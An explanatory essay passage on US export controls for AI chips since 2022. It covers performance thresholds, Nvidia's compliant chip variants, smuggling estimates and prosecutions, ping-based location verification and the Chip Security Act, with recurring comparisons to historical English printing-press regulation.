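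Pitt's ministers had trouble deciding whom to exempt from the bill. They exempted the King's printer and the two university presses in committee. Members didn't realise until the third reading that the bill would apply to Parliament's own papers, and they hastily added a clause to prevent this. The bill became law on 12 July 1799.

Many printers evidently did register, since Prescott calls their returns a vital source for the history of provincial publishing. Nobody knows how many did not. Freemasons' lodges had to make yearly returns under the same Act, and in 1920 the London clerk of the peace estimated that only about half of them did. By then, people had long stopped fearing a masonic revolution, so the estimate is a poor guide to printers in 1800, but it suggests that a register becomes less complete when nobody checks it.

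The government made little use of the Act against its opponents in the press. When it prosecuted radical printers such as Richard Carlile, it usually charged them with seditious libel or blasphemy. Those charges concerned what a printer had published, which a jury could read for itself. The government had little need to trace Carlile through a type founder's accounts, because he published openly and wanted people to know it.

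The register may have deterred some printers who wanted to stay anonymous, but it did not stop the trade from growing. London printing stagnated or shrank in the first years of the nineteenth century. The Act is unlikely to have caused this, since registering was easy and the country was at war. Growth resumed in about 1815, with the register still in force, and continued for the rest of the century.

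Prescott dates the last printers' returns to 1865. Parliament repealed many of the rules for printers and type founders in the Newspapers, Printers, and Reading Rooms Repeal Act 1869, seventy years after Pitt had introduced them. Parts of the 1799 Act stayed in force, and printers still had to put their names on their work.

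## United States export controls on AI chips since 2022

The United States controls sales of AI chips through export licences from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. It does not keep a register of the chips, whereas Pitt's government made everyone who owned a printing press register it.

The present controls began in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It thought China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. It also thought China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell which buyers would do these things, so the bureau restricted exports of the hardware to the whole country.

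The rule covered AI chips above a performance limit, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. It also restricted parts for any supercomputer in China, which BIS defined by computing power within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. This restriction was the closest the rule came to controlling a whole training cluster. BIS expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year and planned to judge most of them under a "presumption of denial", meaning officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception.

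The equipment controls took effect on the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule, and the chip controls two weeks later. Some companies complained that this was too fast. A year later, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

### How American rules reach a factory in Taiwan

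TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, where American export law would not ordinarily apply. BIS controls them through its foreign direct product rule, which extends that law to some goods made abroad.

The BIS rule for advanced chips depends on how a chip was made and where it is going. It applies if the chip is the direct product of certain American software or technology. It also applies if the factory that made the chip, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is a product of American technology. In 2022 the rule applied only if the seller also knew that the chip was going to China or into a computer bound for China.

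Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. TSMC's factories use American machines to deposit and etch layers of material on the wafer. If the chip is above the performance limit, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it to China, even though the Chinese company and the factory are both outside the United States.

The United States can put pressure on TSMC because TSMC needs American machines, spare parts and engineers to keep its factories running. The English Parliament had no such power over Dutch type foundries in 1662.

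The rule depends heavily on what the seller knows. BIS provided a model certificate that companies can use to vouch for a chip along the supply chain, and in 2023 it added five warning signs for exporters to look for. It also extended the rule to chips for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were sent. BIS worried that Chinese companies would set up data centres in other countries and train their models there. For similar reasons it required licences for sales to dozens more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, though it would usually approve sales to buyers there without a Chinese parent company.

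### The formula, and how Nvidia designed around it

BIS had to define an advanced chip in a way that exporters could check. In 2022 it set two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence to be exported to China only if it reached both.

The limit on arithmetic was a score of 4,800. An exporter calculates a chip's score by multiplying the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts the two rates on the same scale. In BIS's example, a chip would reach the limit with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. BIS later named this score total processing performance, or TPP.

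The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second for data passing between the chip and other chips, excluding memory chips. The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange results, so a slow link delays all of them.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, shows how this worked. Nvidia advertised 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

312 × 16 = 4,992

That is 4% over the limit. (Nvidia also advertised twice that speed for data containing many zeros, which the chip can skip, but the formula does not count this.) The A100's link ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the other limit, so the chip needed a licence. BIS probably set both limits with this chip in mind.

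Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did the same arithmetic but had a link of 400 gigabytes per second. It scored 4,992 and needed no licence. Nvidia's next chip, the H100, scores about 15,800, and the Chinese version, the H800, kept that score but had a slower link. For about a year, Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip with more than three times the arithmetic limit.

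BIS closed this gap in October 2023. According to National Law Review, BIS dropped the link speed from the test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that the measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

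The main control now covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. BIS created a lower tier for chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS said that chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

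Nvidia then designed the H20, which does 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

148 × 16 = 2,368

This is just below 2,400. The chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, also just below the 3.2 that would have required a licence. Nvidia kept both figures down by switching off many of the arithmetic units on a full-sized chip.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 test | Licence for China, 2023 test |
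|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 was poor for training but good for running models, which depends heavily on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, and neither formula included memory speed.

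A numerical limit is much less open to dispute than the term "Printing Presse" in the 1662 Act, but the manufacturer also knows from it exactly how good a chip it can still sell.

### Memory, machines and the diffusion rule

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released two more rules (*Public Briefing on Changes to Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The main one, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, restricted high-bandwidth memory. BIS set the limit low enough to cover all the high-bandwidth memory then in production. The restriction was well aimed, since this memory has so few suppliers and Huawei could not build many AI chips without it. But the limit did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so each H20 sold in China still included some.

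The same rule extended the foreign direct product approach to more chip-making machines built abroad. It exempted countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, which had introduced their own controls in 2023 after American pressure. The other rule added about 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List of buyers who need special permission.

The most ambitious rule came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies could have bought freely. Most other countries would each have had a quota through 2027 of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s, though trusted companies would have had ways to get more. China and other countries under an American arms embargo would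 still have faced a presumption of denial.

The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced models, unless their developers had published them. Earlier controls had restricted only the means of making models. The closest English parallel to the control on weights is Star Chamber's restriction on imported books.

Chip companies and several foreign governments objected to the diffusion rule. In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. For the next eighteen months, BIS neither replaced nor formally repealed the rule. Because the rule had overwritten the 2023 list of countries, it was unclear to exporters what applied without it.

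BIS cleared up part of this on 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that companies with Chinese headquarters or parents still needed licences wherever they were, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. For other buyers, BIS was not enforcing licence requirements based only on the country of destination (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). An exporter could therefore sell to a Malaysian data centre company without a licence, but would need one to sell to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company.

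### Four decisions on two chips

American policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that the chip would need a licence after all, citing its memory and link speeds, which the formula had left out. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

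On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, saying Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, more than six times that of the H20.

The decision became law in January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes per second, though exporters still need a licence. The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS appears to have set the TPP limit around an existing product too.

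To qualify for the easier review, an exporter has to certify several things:

- China will get no more than half as much of the product, measured by TPP, as customers in the United States have received since it went on sale.
- Exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers.
- The buyer is not a military user and will screen anyone who rents the chips remotely.
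- If the buyer rents out computing, it will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States.

The condition on model weights is unusual for an export licence. BIS would have difficulty checking compliance, because a Chinese company could copy the weights without sending anything across a border.

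Because of the laboratory test, chips made in Taiwan also have to pass through the United States on their way to China, which lets the government collect its 25% as an import duty. Unlike the Stationers, who profited from enforcing the limits on printing, the government now makes money when a restricted chip is sold, which gives it a reason to relax its controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the change in a BIS press release, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On the day BIS posted the rule, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that the White House adviser David Sacks thought China was rejecting the chip.

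Six months later, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Those chips might go to Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China. The presumption of denial that BIS had kept for Chinese companies abroad would apply to any sent to data centres in other countries.

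### Renting a chip instead of buying one

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in data centres abroad. If a Malaysian company owned the data centre, for example, the chips had not gone to a Chinese buyer, and the customer in China received only the results of the computation.

BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring these chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other countries under an arms embargo. The threshold is a total of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Leading developers train models on tens of thousands of chips, so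 the rule would stop a Chinese company from renting a large training cluster without a licence but still allow smaller jobs.

BIS counts data centres that share resources over a network as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites. The control also applies if the operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

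Star Chamber's 1637 rule for landlords had a similar purpose. The Stationers' wardens could reach a London landlord, but BIS has to influence a data centre in Johor mainly by threatening its future supply of chips.

The November rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. It restored the licence requirements for the countries on the 2023 list and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips sold there would end up in China. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipment.

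The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It is odd for an agency to disclaim authorship of its own regulation, and this suggests that BIS may not have wanted the rule. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of past rentals are open to challenge.

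### The effect on China's supply of chips

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI surveyed large AI clusters in 2025 and found that about 75% of the computing performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive about their machines, so the true Chinese share could be higher. Export controls did not cause the whole gap. American technology companies were spending far more on data centres than Chinese ones, and would probably have had a large lead without the controls.

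Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. That October he said it had fallen to zero. These are round figures from the seller, but few people doubt that the share fell. The last part of the fall came after Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip and Beijing then discouraged people from buying it, so it does not show that Chinese customers had come to prefer Huawei's chips.

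Chinese chip output is harder to measure. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 probably implies more than that. Part of the difference may come from Huawei's stock of processors that TSMC made before discovering who the real customer was. In any case, China was making far fewer chips than its companies wanted.

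The limits on chip-making machines explain much of this shortage, separately from the limits on chips. ASML has never shipped an EUV lithography machine to China, because the Dutch government would not license one. SMIC, China's largest contract chip-maker, instead uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes some layers of the chip several times to draw finer lines. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone containing a processor that SMIC had made this way. But each extra exposure takes time and could ruin the wafer, so SMIC gets fewer good chips from each machine.

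The United States was slower to restrict the older deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government restricted ASML's more advanced models from September 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tightened the American rules in October. Chinese factories bought large numbers of the machines before the deadlines. A machine bought in 2023 can print chips for many years, while the AI chips China bought that year are already going out of date.

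### Do the controls preserve a lead or create a rival?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for the controls in an essay in January 2025. He expected the most powerful AI systems to need millions of chips soon, and argued that controls could decide whether China could get that many. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled American ones at a low reported training cost, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that many of DeepSeek's chips were models Nvidia had sold legally, such as the H800 and H20, or had reached China before the bans.

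The best evidence on this side comes from China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In July 2026, Beijing was reportedly about to allow some H200 purchases. Feng (2026) wrote in *Game-changer?* that the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". A government so committed to self-sufficiency would be unlikely to allow even a few American chips if Huawei could supply enough.

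Critics have argued since the controls began that they speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods that BIS had blocked. Huang, who became the best-known proponent of this view, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. Amodei and Huang both had money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wanted to sell to them.

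Huang's mechanism is plausible. Huawei had struggled to win customers from Nvidia, partly because programmers had spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips. Once Nvidia's best chips were unavailable, Chinese developers had to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and Huawei got the revenue and practice it needed to improve. According to James, Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026, and the H200 had arrived too late to change that.

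But China had been subsidising its own chip industry since at least 2014, so some of this would have happened without the controls. Beijing also kept most H200s out after Washington had agreed to allow their sale, which it would not have needed to do if Chinese companies had wanted only Huawei's chips.

Huawei's dominance in China is also weak evidence of how much computing power China has, because a company can dominate a market that is short of chips. The substitution argument becomes much stronger if Huawei can make enough chips to meet demand, which depends more on SMIC's factories and the supply of memory than on Nvidia's sales. For now, the controls on chipmaking machines have slowed production of the substitutes that the chip controls encouraged.

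That is a reason to treat chips and the machines that make them differently. Selling China more H200s would give it more computing power immediately, and might take some customers from Huawei if Beijing allowed the sales. Selling it EUV machines would let it make its own chips for decades, as the matrices Thomas James brought back from Holland let him cast his own type. Low and colleagues forecast that China will not have commercial EUV machines of its own until at least the late 2030s, which suggests that the restriction on machines could last much longer than any lead from withholding a particular chip.

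## Smuggled chips and the tracking of chip locations

Smugglers probably took several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's Jensen Huang used to say he had seen no evidence of this, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules.

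### How many chips reached China

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled over those two years. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips and a 90% chance that the true number was between 211,000 and 1.09 million.

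Many of these chips were faster than the H100, so Epoch AI also expresses the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations per second. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first started from indictments and news reports about chips that had gone missing or left their lawful route outside China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in all. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, based partly on research into tax evasion, was that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

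The second estimate started from dealers inside China, who can advertise openly because selling these chips is legal there. Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024, and added an allowance for chips imported without a dealer, which gave an estimate of about 700,000. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' own stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers those figures unreliable.

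The two results are fairly close but not independent, since some chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The first also depends heavily on two cases, the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. The Megaspeed figure is an inference. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as missing. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang told the Senate that data centres often leave chips in boxes for weeks or months. Megaspeed may not have unpacked some of the missing chips.

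Epoch AI says that the alleged diversions alone, at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies a legal supply of about 1.2 million, which gives these rough shares:

| Smuggled compute (H100-equivalents) | Compared with legal supply | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 24% | 19% |
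| 660,000 (central) | 55% | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 133% | 57% |

On the central estimate, smuggling added about 50% to the computing power China could get lawfully. Chinese buyers faced resale prices that could be one and a half to two times what the server maker charged. The controls therefore worked partly as a tax, much as the 1586 decree made illegal printing slow and expensive without preventing it.

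The trade was also growing. Epoch AI's central estimates rise from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the ban on the H20 increased demand for smuggled chips. This increase fits Chatham House's view, in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), that the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may have slowed the flow, but in September 2026 Kondi's *Covert Compute* found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

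### Four prosecutions

Drawing on Justice Department documents, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that American prosecutors have charged eleven people in four cases since November 2025. The documents describe a similar pattern in each case: a front company bought the hardware, paperwork named a false buyer, and the goods passed through Southeast Asia on their way to China. Breaking the export law carries up to 20 years in prison.

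In the smallest case, prosecutors say Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, exported 400 A100s and received $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped a second shipment of 50 H200s. The 400 A100s had the computing power of about 126 H100s, far too little to train a leading model.

Hao Global, a Texas company, handled much more. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, bought H100s and H200s from an American supplier and shipped them abroad under labels such as "adapter modules". Prosecutors valued the chips the scheme exported or tried to export at $160 million. The case ended in a plea deal, and Epoch AI uses it to count 1,776 chips as probably having reached China. The United States began to license H200s for sale to China in January 2026.

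In the largest case, prosecutors allege that three men sold $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, though Epoch AI infers from other passages in the indictment that they believe at least half of all the chips did. The Justice Department arrested one of the company's executives. The fourth case, which prosecutors brought in October 2026, concerns a California reseller, Earthmade Computer, and $300 million worth of servers.

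Dennis calculates that the four cases total about $974 million. Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case imply a price of about $31,000 a chip. At that price, 466,000 chips would have cost more than $14 billion, and the four cases would account for about 7% of the smuggling, or 20% if all the Supermicro servers went to China.

Catching a smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments, but American agents have no power to seize chips already in Shenzhen, so a prosecution can only deter or interrupt future shipments. The Stationers' wardens, by contrast, could destroy an illegal press.

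### Who checks the buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is small for this task. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2024 and $235 million for 2026, to license and police exports of everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth thirteen times the bureau's 2024 budget. BIS has fewer than 600 staff, and in 2023 one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

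Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that these limits have made it almost impossible for BIS to crack down on smuggling, which is a little too strong given the four prosecutions. BIS uses trade records, licence data, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to foreign buyers, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that these methods catch smugglers. He thinks the realistic aim is to break up large smuggling rings, since no enforcement agency could stop every shipment.

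BIS therefore relies on sellers. American export law treats a seller as knowing where a chip is going if he is aware that the destination is highly probable, or if he deliberately avoids finding out. A seller who notices a warning sign, such as a buyer with no obvious use for the servers, has to resolve it before shipping. L'Estrange wanted officials to question type founders and joiners about their customers, whereas BIS expects suppliers to question their customers directly.

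Tracking AI chips is hard because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone installs it, and each may know only the next buyer. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), Feldgoise describes server companies selling to a buyer they think is legitimate but who is in China. Huang told the Senate that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer".

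Chip sellers also have little incentive to check whether their customers are smugglers. Nvidia loses a sale whenever it finds one, whereas the Stationers gained from finding an illegal press.

The Megaspeed case shows both what a seller can discover and why the government might not want to depend on the seller. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's shipments until, in Jensen Huang's words, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. He also admitted that he had not told Nvidia's board about his affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

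The US government blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). Mollman reported in *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny* (2026) that Democrats in Congress have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia improperly influenced the federal investigation of the company. Nvidia reportedly told investigators that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given it permission to contact them. The Commerce Department says Kessler gave no such permission.

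*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), published in October, reported that American officials had found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. Early in November, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). This test is crude, because a large company could pass it while renting nearly half its chips to Chinese customers.

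Nvidia next moved to track the chips themselves. On 30 November it said that "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. BIS will be able to audit the results, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia is also looking for a chief compliance officer from outside the company.

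Fleet Intelligence runs a small program on the customer's servers to collect data on the chips' condition and inventory. It combines this data with signal delays to estimate where the chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software was optional until now and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025.

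### Measuring distance with a signal

Location verification means checking by technical means where a chip is. Satellite positioning (GPS), the obvious method, works poorly because its signals barely penetrate a data centre and are fairly easy to fake. IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed using the delay of a signal instead, which is much less precise but harder to falsify.

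To check where a chip is, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signed number, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

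maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within (10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and every router adds delay.

Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the trusted server is in neighbouring Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the chip answers within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away and can't be in China.

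Someone hiding a chip can delay its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so he can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A slow reply proves little by itself because the network may be busy, so the server can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply. If the chip never replies quickly enough, BIS has a reason to send an inspector.

The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip in China could reply to a server in Hanoi within 2 milliseconds. The method also relies on a practical speed limit for signals rather than an absolute one. Radio signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond reply could come from at most 1,500 kilometres away.

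The scheme depends on each chip's key staying secret. Somebody with physical access might extract the key and use another device near the server to answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but they have yet to show that it works on thousands of chips in ordinary use.

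IAPS thinks the delay method could be implemented with software alone and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, the method has already worked in a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. IAPS also suggests combining it with a central register of chips, which would give BIS a list similar to the one of printing press owners that Pitt's government began in 1799.

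### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET researchers Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the main ways to check a chip's location. They considered inventory software and inspections in person, by video and by post. They also considered having the chip report its location using GPS, the networks it connects to, or signal delay, a method they call ping-based verification.

They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and ping-based verification met all four tests. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Inventory software was one of the methods that failed, so the value of Fleet Intelligence probably depends on how well Nvidia protects its delay measurements from the customers who run the software on their servers.

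The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, comparing the cost of the two remaining methods and the number of diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This makes sense because a server can check thousands of distant chips automatically, while an inspector has to travel to each site.

CSET thinks pings have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. It thinks location checks would give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

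A chip cannot respond to a ping while it is still in its box, which matters if data centres do leave chips packed for months. BIS could set a deadline for a new chip's first response, but a smuggler could move the chip a long way before then. Chips already in China would probably never respond, just as the 1662 Act's rules for suppliers did not cover the presses London already had.

### The Chip Security Act

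Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require exporters to check where advanced chips are. It would also make them report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to the terms quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year after the Act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The department could choose location pings, but periodic inspections would also count. Rehman objects that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, and argues that inspections should be random, as they are for nuclear material.

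The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put it in writing. However, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory less than three weeks later, which suggests that Foster was right.

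By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the measures needed before going into the defence bill, and congressional leaders expected to release its text within days. One of the other two chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

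Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers a share of smugglers' fines, much as the 1662 Act rewarded informers.

### Security, sales and privacy

Critics worry that a chip that can report its location could do other things too. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 could be tracked and shut down remotely, as Schneier recounts in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had such features and has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

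CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that would hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. Even so, a chip can answer a ping without having a kill switch, so a buyer's engineers could reasonably accept pings and refuse kill switches.

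A customer suspicious of location checks might buy from Huawei instead. This threat is limited for now because Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China, but it will grow if Chinese production does. CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would increase American sales, because BIS could approve exports that it would otherwise refuse for fear of smuggling. That is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where the November 2026 rule restored licence requirements because of the risk of diversion. But sales would rise only if BIS approved more licences, which the bill would not guarantee.

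On privacy, the group points out that companies would prove where their chips were, so the government would not monitor them directly. A ping reveals only a rough distance and nothing about the customer's data. Customers already face more intrusive tracking. American authorities have hidden location devices in some shipments of AI servers, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

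Nvidia has also argued that smugglers could defeat the checks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but replies that a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips at once. This is a good answer for training clusters, which the controls mainly aim to prevent, but it is less convincing for someone smuggling a few dozen chips.

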